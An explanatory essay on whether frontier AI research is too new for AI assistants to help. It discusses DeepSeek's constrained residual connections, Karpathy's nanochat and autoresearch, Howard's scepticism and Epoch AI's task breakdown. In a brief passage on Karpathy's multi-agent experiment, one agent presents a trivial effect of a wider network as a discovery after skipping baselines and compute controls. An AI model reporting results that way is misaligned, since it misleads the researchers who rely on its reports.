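# Whether frontier machine-learning research is too new for AI assistants to help

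## What frontier labs do, and what makes work new to an AI model

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They also use those models to build the next ones. An AI assistant is a language model that helps with work. It may complete code, answer questions, or act as an agent, reading files, running programs and taking many steps on its own towards a goal. Labs have two advantages over other firms that use AI assistants. First, they get each model early. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, marks when staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from when the model was released. Second, their staff are skilled at using the models, because many of them built the models and use them all day. One Anthropic employee quoted in the same piece had gone about five months without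 writing any code by hand.

So labs ought to gain more from AI assistance than anyone else. But an assistant learned from what people had already written, and labs stay at the frontier by doing things that nobody has written up, so it may be less useful for that work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had a similar problem in 2025 while writing nanochat, a small codebase for training a chat model. If the problem is general, assistants help least where labs most need help, and labs may gain little from their advantage. Whether that happens depends on what lab work consists of and on what "new" means for a model.

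### One improvement, from idea to adoption

Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* calls the way leading labs organise their training teams "a closely guarded secret". The best example therefore comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes a good deal. DeepSeek isn't quite at the frontier, and put its own V4 model roughly three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning, but it does the same sort of work.

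A language model is a stack of layers, and its architecture is the design of that stack: which layers it has and how they connect. Almost all current models share one piece of wiring, the residual connection, in which each layer adds its result to the signal it received:

x_next = x + F(x)

Here x is the signal, a long list of numbers, and F is whatever the layer computes. Because x itself travels on untouched, training stays stable even in very deep networks. A 2024 design called Hyper-Connections widened this channel into several parallel streams and added a matrix H, which the model learns, to mix them:

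x_next = H·x + (the layer's contribution)

The change made models better, but it didn't scale. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the way small distortions multiply as each layer applies its own H to the previous layer's output. A gain of 1.1 per layer would compound to about 300 over sixty layers. In a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the combined gain peaked at 3,000, where a healthy value is 1. Around step 12,000 of training, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, suddenly surged.

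They restricted H to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. If two streams carrying 10 and 2 are mixed with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they become 7.6 and 4.4, and the total is still 12. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the signal no longer explodes as it passes through many layers. The program makes the learned numbers positive, then uses an algorithm from 1967 to rescale columns and rows in turn until each sums to 1.

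The next step is to write code that runs the idea efficiently on the hardware. With four streams, Hyper-Connections read about ten times as many numbers from memory as a plain residual connection does to maintain the signal. The DeepSeek team wrote its own low-level routines for the graphics chips, recomputed some values instead of storing them, and reorganized the communication between machines. With these changes, the new design added 6.7% to training time. Code like this is part of a lab's research infrastructure, the systems it uses to train, test and run its models, and most labs keep it private.

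Labs test a change on a small scale before committing to it. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's open AI, calls this "derisking". For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the team ran most architecture tests on a 1-billion-parameter model. The tests used 45 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the full training run used 11 trillion. One test took about a day and a half on eight chips. The team changed one thing at a time so that it could tell what caused each result. Labs can safely drop a change that hurts a small model, but one that helps may still fail in a large model, which is roughly what happened to Hyper-Connections.

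This testing is a large part of the job. The SmolLM3 team ran over 100 such experiments, and tests and debugging used 161,280 chip-hours, or 58% of what the main run took. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that final training runs used less than half of the research computing at all three companies it compared, which included MiniMax and Z.ai.

Labs do the large training run, the long computation that sets a model's parameters, after smaller experiments. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens with the constrained connections built in. Someone had judged from the smaller experiments that the design was worth the risk. The model also used a new attention mechanism (the part that lets each token draw on earlier ones) and a different optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), so only the smaller tests, not its final scores, can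 show how much the connections contributed.

Anthropic divides this work into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next). The distinction is useful, but the two were hard to separate in the DeepSeek case, because the idea would have been worthless if it had taken 50% more time.

### How a model comes to know things

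Everything an assistant brings to such work comes from one of three sources. The largest is pre-training, in which the model reads an enormous body of text and code, much of it public, and training adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token a little better. The model learns well what many people have written about many times, such as the residual connection, but it may not learn a trick that appears in a single obscure forum post.

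The model then practises through reinforcement learning. It attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and training makes well-rated behaviour more likely. DeepSeek trained separate specialists this way in mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, each after a round of learning from chosen examples, and then trained a single model to imitate them. Practice can teach a model skills that no text spells out. But it requires a scorer, and it is harder to score whether a research direction is promising than whether a program passes its tests.

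The remaining route is context, the material the model can read while it works, such as code, documents and error messages. Reading it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the information lasts only as long as it stays in context. DeepSeek's V4 models accept a million tokens of context. Megatron-LM, a widely used public training library, has 269,000 lines by Hugging Face's count. At ten tokens a line, which is a rough guess, the library would be more than twice as long as that context can hold.

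### Out-of-distribution

Researchers call material out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained on. The term comes from statistics. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines a probability distribution as a function that describes how likely different outcomes are, and a model's training data make some inputs likely and others very unlikely. A picture of a lorry is clearly out-of-distribution for a small classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs, but the boundary is much harder to draw for a model trained on a good part of the internet.

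Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, acknowledge the difficulty and work around it with a toy. They trained a small model on nothing but simple stories that another AI had generated, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then fed it stories with typos. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, broke the model's internal signal into separate features, roughly its concepts. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active. From this they built a score for how far an input lies from familiar ground:

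score = (reconstruction error) / s + Σ z_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

The first term measures the second network's error in rebuilding the signal, relative to its typical error s. In the sum, z_i is the strength of feature i and p_i is the share of training examples that contain it, so rare features count for more. A feature that appears in 1% of examples gets a weight of about 4.6, and one that appears in half gets zero.

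The result is a sliding scale, which seems right for the concept, but it is less clear that the scale measures the kind of newness that matters in a lab. The team also put typos into the questions of a standard knowledge test. With 5% of words affected, the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. But large models have surely seen plenty of typos on the internet, and the drop may come as much from damage to the questions as from their unfamiliarity. Nobody has shown that scores on a scale like this one rise with the originality of a research idea.

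*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other measures, including accuracy on out-of-distribution data, the gap between that and accuracy on familiar data, and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. These don't settle whether research work is unfamiliar to a model either, because someone has to decide which data count as unfamiliar before using them.

DeepSeek's constrained connections, new in December 2025, were new only as a combination of existing ideas. Residual connections had been standard for most of a decade, and the rescaling algorithm dates from 1967. A model with later training data may also have the paper in that data, so this kind of newness is temporary, at least when labs publish their work.

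### Three kinds of novelty

"New to the model" covers at least three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest kind of new work involves code that the model has never seen. According to Hugging Face, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, built its internal training library by copying and modifying TorchTitan, a public one. An assistant that learned from public code could know TorchTitan well without knowing the private changes. It might call a function the way the public version expects, and the program would fail or, worse, run and do something slightly different. The assistant can open the files that contain the facts it needs, so success depends on finding and using the right ones, not on new ideas.

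An assistant can help only partly with a method that nobody has written down. If a researcher had asked one in the autumn of 2025 to stabilise Hyper-Connections, it would have found no document containing the answer. Once the researcher had explained the idea, it could still have helped with parts of the work, because matrices with fixed row sums and routines for graphics chips are both well documented. But it would have lacked experience of how this design fails, such as the DeepSeek team gained by watching a loss curve jump at step 12,000.

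Other questions, including some on familiar topics, have answers that are hard to recognise. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026), the blogger Giles Thomas tried well-known adjustments on a small model in the style of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. One of them, gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training step, lowered the loss by 0.014. He then reran the unmodified version, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the run's chance elements. The loss fell by 0.018 with one new seed and by 0.038 with another. When he held the model's starting values fixed and varied only the later randomness, the clipping result was still within the range that chance could produce, so the experiment didn't show whether clipping had helped. The assistant would have known all the techniques involved, which are covered in textbooks. More reading wouldn't help it much, because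 it would need more runs and some judgement about when to stop. People face this difficulty too, so it counts against the assistant only if the assistant handles it worse.

Real projects mix the three. The DeepSeek work involved private routines, an unpublished method, and some delicate measurements. The full Hyper-Connections design lowered the loss by 0.027, of which the mixing matrix H accounted for 0.022 and the two other components together for 0.005. The noise in Thomas's tiny model would have hidden a difference of 0.005, but it is a poor guide to the noise in DeepSeek's models.

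### Measuring help

The natural measure is the speed-up, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so 2x means half the time. Speed-up is hard to estimate for research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available methods and lists many drawbacks to them.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers. SWE-bench, for example, supplies a real codebase and a bug report, and a model succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they mostly cover software engineering, and many draw on public material that may have leaked into training data. The reliance on public material matters especially here, because a test built from public code shows little about how well an assistant handles work that isn't public, and if anything will overstate its ability.

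Self-reports cover the real work because they come from the people doing it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic sells the model, but it said it expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since developers are known to overestimate the help they get. Producing four times as much also doesn't mean finishing a given task four times as fast.

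Usage logs record what people did with the assistant, so they avoid distortions from memory and flattery. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often a coding session succeeds without correction, with a Claude model judging success, and reported 76% for the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. Logs could also show which kinds of work people use the assistant for. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts lab work into six categories and proposes separating uses such as writing experiment code from uses such as choosing the next experiment. However, logs don't include the same task done without the assistant for comparison.

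Randomised trials supply that comparison. Researchers randomly assign tasks to people with AI, people without it, and sometimes AI alone. Trials give the strongest evidence on cause and effect, but they are also the slowest and most expensive way to collect it because they need skilled participants. Their results depend heavily on the participants' skill and on the choice of tasks. Trials also suit original research poorly, because they need many comparable tasks and a lab invents a given architecture only once.

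## The arguments for and against

The plainest statement of the case that frontier research is too new for AI assistants comes from one man's experience with one program. On 13 October 2025 Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small imitation of ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison, who wrote about it the same day, reported that four hours on rented chips, at a cost of about $100, were enough to train a version that could hold a conversation. Somebody asked Karpathy how much of the code he had written by hand. Basically all of it, he replied, with some help from autocomplete. He had tried the coding agents Claude and Codex a few times and found them "net unhelpful", and a Hacker News thread quotes his guess at the reason: "possibly the repo is too far off the data distribution." (The repo, or repository, is the project's collection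 of code.)

Karpathy was not hostile to these tools. As Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of ‘Vibe Coding’ Says Vibe Coding Can’t Cut It* pointed out, he had coined the term "vibe coding" for letting an AI write a program without looking closely at the result, though he recommended it for throwaway weekend projects. He had also left OpenAI more than a year before, so he wasn't selling a model or criticizing a competitor's.

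### Karpathy's account of nanochat

Within a day or two of nanochat's release, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy why AI models had been so little use in building it, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The project had taken Karpathy a bit more than a month. He said agents did well on boilerplate, the routine code that appears all over the internet in much the same form, but nanochat had little of it. He had arranged the program in his own way, and every piece had to fit precisely. He said the models kept misunderstanding it because they had "too much memory" of how people usually do things.

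Karpathy's example concerned training on several chips at once. In nanochat, eight graphics chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different text. Each chip computes a gradient, a list of which way and how much to change each parameter so that the model predicts better. The chips have to combine their gradients before the program changes any parameters, or the eight copies would drift apart. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has a standard container for this called Distributed Data Parallel, or DDP. A programmer wraps the model in DDP, which shares the gradients automatically while the chips are still computing them. Karpathy instead wrote his own routine that shares the gradients inside the optimizer, but the AI assistants kept trying to bring DDP back.

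He also complained that the agents filled the code with error handling suited to a commercial product, when he was content to rely on a few assumptions, and that they called out-of-date functions. He had to instruct them in English, which he found slower than going to the right place in the file, typing a few letters and letting autocomplete finish the line. He could clean up an agent's code, but then using the agent saved him no work.

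The models did help with some code for generating a report, which was routine and not critical if it went wrong. They also helped him rewrite the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, in Rust, a fast programming language that was fairly new to him. He fully understood his existing Python version and had tests, so he could check whether the new one worked. There is also a lot of Rust code online for models to learn from.

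He proposes that the model's strong memory of the usual method overrides the code at hand. A PyTorch program that runs on eight chips is very likely to use DDP. Karpathy's routine was in the files, but it was only one example against all the others in the model's training data.

In the same conversation, Patel had calculated that a large Llama 3 model keeps about 0.07 bits of information for each token it reads in pre-training, while each token in its context takes up about 320 kilobytes of working storage, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what a model learned in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and its context to working memory. One would therefore expect a model to favour its context over its training. With DDP it apparently didn't, so a model can have a fact in its context and still not act on it. As a remedy, Karpathy suggested stripping out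 some of the knowledge and keeping what he called a "cognitive core", which could solve problems but would remember less.

Patel then pointed out that people who expect AI to improve explosively usually expect it to start by automating AI research, and Karpathy was reporting that models were especially bad at that. Karpathy agreed that this was part of why he expected progress to take longer. He said the models weren't good at "code that has never been written before", which is what labs are trying to produce.

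Patel pointed out a gap in this reasoning. The techniques in nanochat were mostly in published papers, and probably in public code too, so he asked why a model couldn't add one of them correctly. Karpathy answered that the models "know, but they don't fully know", and that they couldn't fit a known technique to his style, his code and its assumptions. This is a different problem from the one he had started with. It makes nanochat decent evidence about how assistants of October 2025 coped with code that has its own conventions, which labs have plenty of, but weak evidence about new architectures, because nanochat contained hardly any. Some of his complaints, such as the time it takes to type instructions, had nothing to do with newness.

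### Howard's stronger version

Jeremy Howard, who helped invent large language models in 2018 and teaches a well-known machine-learning course, goes further. In a March 2026 podcast, excerpted in the forum post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, he said that his research keeps him at or beyond the edge of the training data. Several times a day, he said, a model that has been very clever becomes "worse than stupid", and there is no point in continuing. When he asks for a design for something that few people have designed before, he gets the design of something superficially similar, which is often what he wants to get away from.

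Howard thinks the limit is mathematical. A curve fitted to points on a graph may run sensibly between them and then veer off wildly past the last one. Language models do the same in many more dimensions, he says, so they can extrapolate but won't do it well. He thinks they are good at combining things, and his example is a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run) that Claude wrote in the language Rust. Anthropic presented it as a fresh implementation, since Claude had no access to any compiler's source code while writing it. Howard replies that Claude had seen LLVM, a very widely used foundation for compilers, many times in training. LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, had told him that the new compiler repeated a design choice in LLVM that Lattner regretted and that nobody else had copied.

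The LLVM detail is good evidence that Claude drew on LLVM. The picture of the curve is less convincing. With one dimension, it is obvious which points lie beyond the data, but a programming task has many features. Suppose a task has 1,000 independent features, and each falls within its usual range 99% of the time. The chance that all of them do is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. Nearly every real task would then fall outside the usual range on at least one feature, including tasks that models do well.

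Howard's account of his own output matters more here. He says a language model types perhaps 90% of his new code but hasn't made him much more productive, because typing was never the slow part. He cites the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who guessed decades ago that better programming languages might improve productivity by 30% at most. This argument would hold even if a model handled new code perfectly, so it doesn't depend on his first.

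Others agree with Karpathy about the pace of AI. jamesbrandecon (2026), in *Let’s teach an LLM to play a game*, argues that if training a model on every known theorem taught it to prove harder ones, a lab could spend heavily once and then get new research indefinitely. If models instead mostly interpolate between what they have seen, labs have to pay to teach them each important subject, and the models then help connect fields that people hadn't connected. He regards that as very useful, but it makes a sudden take-off harder to imagine.

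### Most progress is incremental

The usual reply accepts much of this but denies that it matters. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that "eureka" moments rarely drive AI forward. It gives two examples of such moments: the Transformer, which is the architecture behind all current frontier models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Ideas of that size arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says that Claude excels at this work. It cites Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and adds that the perspiration is increasingly automated.

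Some of Karpathy's own work supports this. A few years ago he rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Applying 33 years of better methods roughly halved its error. To go further he needed more data and more computing, and he concluded that progress had come about equally from every source. In January 2026 he reported that nanochat could match GPT-2 for about $73. Training GPT-2 had cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Better chips account for part of the saving, and many of nanochat's latest improvements came from another public project. Neither result depended on a single brilliant idea.

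How much this helps depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose that, before AI, a researcher spent a share n of working time on things an assistant can't help with, and that the assistant speeds up everything else by a factor s. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (n + (1 − n) / s)

If an assistant can't speed up 5% of a researcher's work but makes the rest 10 times as fast, the researcher works 6.9 times as fast overall. If it can't speed up 30%, the overall figure drops to 2.7, and even an infinitely fast assistant couldn't raise it above 3.3. Anthropic puts the direction-setting part of the work below 10%, which is why it can claim compounding gains even if Claude never develops good research judgement. By the same formula, Brooks's 30% gain corresponds to a tool that removes about 23% of the work and leaves the rest unchanged. Two people could agree on which tasks an assistant can't help with and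 still disagree about how much it would speed up a lab, because they assume those tasks take up different shares of the work.

Anthropic's version has some weak points besides coming from the company that sells Claude. The formula leaves out waiting time. If an experiment occupies the chips for three days, writing its code in an hour instead of a day doesn't save much, and Anthropic itself lists computing power among the things that might hold progress back. Incremental work can also be unfamiliar. DeepSeek's constrained connections were an incremental change to a standard design, but they needed an unpublished idea and custom routines for the chips. Labs take their small steps in private code, so if assistants struggle with that code as they did with nanochat, n will be a good deal larger than the time spent choosing directions. Anthropic also concedes that nobody knows whether today's training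 methods can produce the judgement needed to choose problems.

The reply also concerns where new methods come from. One commenter under the post on Howard notes that several groups often solve an old problem at almost the same time. Suppose the solution needs five ideas. When only three are public, someone has to notice them, see how they fit and invent the other two. When four are public, only one is left to invent, and when all five are, the task is to find and combine them. Models can draw on more published ideas than any person, so they ought to be good at that last stage. The commenter thinks they are still worse than people at combining ideas, and especially at inventing the missing one, but isn't sure either weakness will last. Howard thinks models combine things well but says nobody yet knows how far that ability goes, so the two disagree only in degree.

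Another commenter finds that models fail mostly because they lack context about the problem. He reports that when Claude is given everything he knows about a research question, including the dead ends and why they failed, it comes close to matching him or does better. But he also reports that Claude is bad at gathering that context itself, so he writes it out at length, and it would often be quicker to do the job himself. This is only one person's impression. Context may well make up for unfamiliarity, but people tend to forget that the time spent supplying it reduces the speed-up.

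### What changed in December 2025

Karpathy's own position changed quickly. In March, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reported an interview in which he described a tipping point in December 2025. Until then he had written about 80% of his code and left the rest to agents. In December the proportions reversed, and he said he had probably not typed a line of code since. On 26 February 2026, in a post that Willison quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", though he attached "a number of asterisks". He attributed the change to models that were better, more tenacious and more coherent over long tasks.

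Agents couldn't help Karpathy with nanochat's code in October, but by March 2026 he was using that code to test autoresearch, his system for letting an agent run training experiments on a small model by itself. The agent found about 20 changes that sped up training. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, quotes his new prediction that all the frontier labs would do the same at scale. He admitted that a frontier lab's code is far larger than the 630 lines his agent worked on, but called the difference "just engineering". He expected agents to tune small models, the best ideas to move up to bigger ones, and people to "(optionally) contribute on the edges".

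This refutes the simplest reading of his October remarks, that a model can't be useful on a codebase as unusual as his. The barrier he described lasted about two months, which also weakens any forecast that relies on it. He had given it as a reason to expect AI research to be hard to automate.

The change doesn't refute everything he said, though. His "decade" in the October interview was for agents that could do an employee's job, learning continually and using a computer as a person does, and a good coding agent falls short of that. Nor does the change show that models got better at unfamiliar things. Nanochat had been public since October, and later models may have trained on it or on more tasks like it. If so, the code was closer to their training data, and the next unusual codebase could cause the same trouble.

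The change is also little evidence that agents can come up with good research ideas. In February 2026, two months after the tipping point, Karpathy was still reporting that agents couldn't improve nanochat when he left them to decide how. gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take: AI Agents Still Can't Optimize My Code* (2026) describes the task as closer to carrying out the scientific method than to writing code. Rhodes's *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* describes a test in which Karpathy ran several agents as a small research group. The agents skipped strong baselines and didn't control for how much computing each run used. One reported that widening the network lowered its error, which was not a discovery, because a bigger network that trains for longer nearly always has lower error. Karpathy concluded that agents are very good at implementing well-described ideas but "don't creatively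 generate them".

A month later, autoresearch was finding improvements by itself. The two reports can be reconciled because autoresearch gave its agent one number to improve and a fixed time for each experiment, so a wider network couldn't win just by using more computing. The February failures were errors of experimental method on ordinary material. Textbooks warn against comparing a big network with a small one and calling the difference a discovery.

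Karpathy was independent when he reversed himself and when he launched autoresearch, so neither needs much discounting for self-interest. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pre-training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). His remarks about Claude since then, such as his comment in June that people could now ask Claude Fable 5 to run giant research projects, come from an employee of the company that makes it.

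### Whether anyone can check the result

Karpathy had already offered another explanation in *Verifiability*, an essay published in November 2025, a month after the nanochat interview. He argues that the best predictor of what AI will automate is whether the work can be checked automatically. The task must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from scratch, it must be practical to make many attempts, and an automatic process must score each one. A model can practise a task like that through reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek's specialists did, and can become better than the best human experts. For anything else, labs have to hope that skill carries over from other tasks, or use weaker methods such as imitation.

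On this view, a task's newness matters less than how easily its results can be measured. An assistant can help reduce the training time of a strange new architecture, because each attempt can be timed, but it is poorly suited to deciding which of two familiar architectures should get next month's computing budget, because the results arrive late and are hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Karpathy made a similar point about autoresearch, saying that an agent can work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

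Checking helps during training, when it determines what a model gets to practise, and on the job, when an agent can try something, see it fail and try again. Willison gives an example of the second. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, Shopify software that hundreds of people had been improving for 20 years. After about 120 experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on his benchmark. Willison gives much of the credit to Liquid's 974 automatic tests, which let the agent see at once when a change had broken something. But Liquid's code is public, so a model could well have learned it in training, and the case can't show that tests would help as much with code no model has seen.

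Much of the evidence, including Karpathy's successes on nanochat, doesn't show whether AI assistants do well because the work can be tested or because similar code is public. His Rust tokenizer had tests, and there was also a great deal of public Rust, so both explanations predict that it would go well.

Checkability explains the DDP quarrel rather neatly, I think a reader may fairly object, only in hindsight.

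A program that used DDP would presumably have trained well, so no automatic test would have marked the models' suggestion as wrong. But the suggestion went against Karpathy's wish for a short, clean program that people could learn from, and nobody has an easy test for that. If he is right about checkability, the agents' problem was poor taste, and the unusual codebase only revealed it.

The two explanations also overlap, as Karpathy has acknowledged. Labs can generate practice tasks wherever answers are easy to check, and those tasks become part of what the model has trained on. In April 2026 he added that labs put the most effort into skills that businesses will pay for. In a post that traeai reproduces, he says a model inside its data distribution is flying, while outside it the model is "off-roading in the jungle with a machete". He kept the idea of a training distribution but changed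 his account of what determines its borders, from what people have put on the internet to what labs can score and sell.

This complicates the argument about labs, because a frontier lab decides what its models practise. To get an assistant that is good at its own kind of research, it can build practice tasks from that research, provided it can score them. A firm that buys a finished model can't do this as easily.

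### What the claim would have to predict

If people call a task out-of-distribution only after a model has failed at it, the label can't explain the failure. A Hacker News reader hinted at this objection when he joked that Karpathy's guess about the data distribution explained why the models had always been useless to him, since everything he did was too far off the distribution. A commenter on the Howard post makes the same complaint. It is hard to name a task outside the distribution once the distribution includes everything anyone has written and everything that could come from recombining it.

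The label can stretch in the other direction too. When Claude wrote a working compiler, Howard counted the compiler as inside the distribution. When agents began to succeed on Karpathy's code, a defender could say that the distribution had grown. Failures and successes would both confirm the theory. Howard at least had separate evidence in the copied LLVM choice, which someone could find by reading the code without knowing whether the compiler worked.

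A useful test of the claim needs a measure of how new each task is, chosen before anyone attempts it. A tester might compare the date a method became public with the date the model's training data end, or count how often a pattern appears in public code. If the claim is right, assistants should do worse on newer tasks than on older ones that are equally long, hard and easy to check. Without those controls the result would mean little, since new work is often also hard.

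Even if assistants do worse on unfamiliar tasks, they don't necessarily help less with them, because people are also slower at unfamiliar things. Say a researcher needs two hours for a familiar task and ten for an unfamiliar one, and an assistant cuts these to one hour and five hours. The unfamiliar task still takes longer, but the speed-up is 2x for both. For the labs to gain less from AI than their advantages suggest, newness has to reduce the assistant's performance more than the researcher's.

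Karpathy's DDP story suggests a better, more specific prediction. If an assistant's memory of the usual method overrides the code in front of it, its mistakes will tend towards the common version. Somebody could test this by having an assistant repeatedly make the same set of changes to two copies of a training program, identical except that one uses DDP to share gradients between chips and the other uses a custom routine.

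If newness is the obstacle, the assistant will fail more often on the custom copy, and its failures will tend to reintroduce DDP. If the obstacle is missing information, a paragraph explaining the routine should close most of the gap. (gu-log mentions a similar remedy, a structured file that records why the code is written as it is.) If the obstacle is checking, the gap should be small whenever the assistant can run a test that compares the two copies' gradients, and it should do worse on both copies when it can't. Karpathy's account couldn't include such a comparison, because he was trying to finish a program.

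Small, artificial tasks may be the place to start. Another commenter on the Howard post points to work by Melanie Mitchell and colleagues, who gave models familiar letter puzzles with a slightly altered alphabet and found weaknesses. Such puzzles let researchers control how new a task is, but they are very different from designing an architecture. A different commenter, who built a private test with unfamiliar tools, found that the software wrapped around a model affected the results more than the choice of model did. He published no figures, but his result is a reason not to treat any one failure as a fact about language models in general.

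### Where the views part

Hardly anyone in this argument now says that assistants are useless to AI researchers, and Anthropic agrees that people are still better at choosing the important questions. The dispute is about the work in between, and part of it is over how much of a lab's time goes to work with no close precedent in the training data. Anthropic's argument depends on that share being small, while the argument Karpathy made in October 2025 depends on it being large.

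Both sides accept that a model can read private code it has never seen, but it isn't clear whether reading the code makes up for not having trained on it, or how much of a researcher's time it takes to supply what the files leave out. It is also unclear whether assistants can find a good combination of known ideas for a new method or can only build one that a person has described. When assistants struggle with unclear experimental results, some people blame the newness of the research and others blame the lack of a way to check the answer. If the lack of a check is to blame, assistants should also struggle with ambiguous results on textbook material, as Karpathy's research group of agents did.

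Programmers at ordinary software firms, like those at AI labs, work in private code, but they seldom need a method that nobody has published. If newness is the main obstacle to AI assistance, labs should gain less than those firms on similar tasks with similar tools. Labs could well gain more if the main obstacle is checking the assistant's work, because so much of what labs do produces a numerical result.

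## How much of a frontier lab's work is new

How much of a lab's work is new depends on how its people spend their time, and labs don't appear to have published that information. The nearest thing is a list of what AI researchers do that Epoch AI drew up in June 2026 to track automation.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks. For the United States they use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs. The entry closest to a lab researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anything done at a lab. Epoch AI therefore compiled a narrower list from earlier literature and brainstorming, with more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

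Each phase contains smaller tasks. "Run", for instance, covers watching training and test runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping released models available to users. The DeepSeek team was watching a training run when it saw the loss jump at step 12,000. The breakdown splits a task in two whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. Tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, got particular care because people disagree about them.

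They then scored each task from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally useful, for example to look something up. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction, and the person joins them. At 4, it completes most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

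This scoring comes from an Epoch AI newsletter post, which calls it "quite subjective" and, like the newsletter's other posts, gives only its writers' views. The scale measures who does the work, not how long it takes, so an assistant could lead a task at level 4 and still save no time if the person spent hours correcting it.

People who have recently built a model give a clearer idea of which tasks would score high and low. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, asked nine core contributors to rate 11 kinds of task on a similar five-level scale. They put deployment and running and monitoring experiments at level 4. They put the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at level 2, where the AI follows a procedure that people have specified and people handle the exceptions. None of the nine rated either kind of design above 3. They were judging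 their own tools at an organisation outside the leading labs, but the order matches what AI researchers expected two years earlier. In *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen's interviewees thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and gave novelty as one reason.

Anthropic has since applied Epoch AI's scale to its own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at level 3 or above. That leaves less than 10% at level 2 or below, where the ZGCM-1 team put architecture design. Either architecture design makes up little of Anthropic's work, or Claude does more of it than the ZGCM-1 team's agents did. Anthropic published only totals, so it isn't clear which is true.

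### Which phases contain new work

Epoch AI doesn't sort its tasks by newness, but its descriptions are specific enough for a rough attempt.

| Phase | What it covers | What is likely to be new to an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Little in the techniques, but the evidence is often unclear |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Methods nobody has written down |
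| Build | Code and datasets | Private code |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Private systems, and the ways a new design can fail |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, models' behaviour, other people's work | Little in the techniques, but the results are often unclear |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Very little |

By this sorting, only design regularly needs a method that nobody has written down, and much of design consists of choosing or combining known methods, as the DeepSeek team did. Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where people compete to train a small model as fast as possible, let outsiders check how many of the winning ideas were invented for the contest. Most of the build and run work involves private code. So the share of a lab's work that is too new for assistants is large if they struggle with any code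 they haven't seen, but may be quite small if they struggle only with unpublished methods.

Deciding and analysing are harder to place, because people also struggle with unclear evidence, and assistants may not always do worse. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Choosing between two ideas is much easier than planning a year's research, but planning involves such choices.

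### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) sorted the tokens written by the company's research agents into Epoch AI's categories. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every kind of work had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

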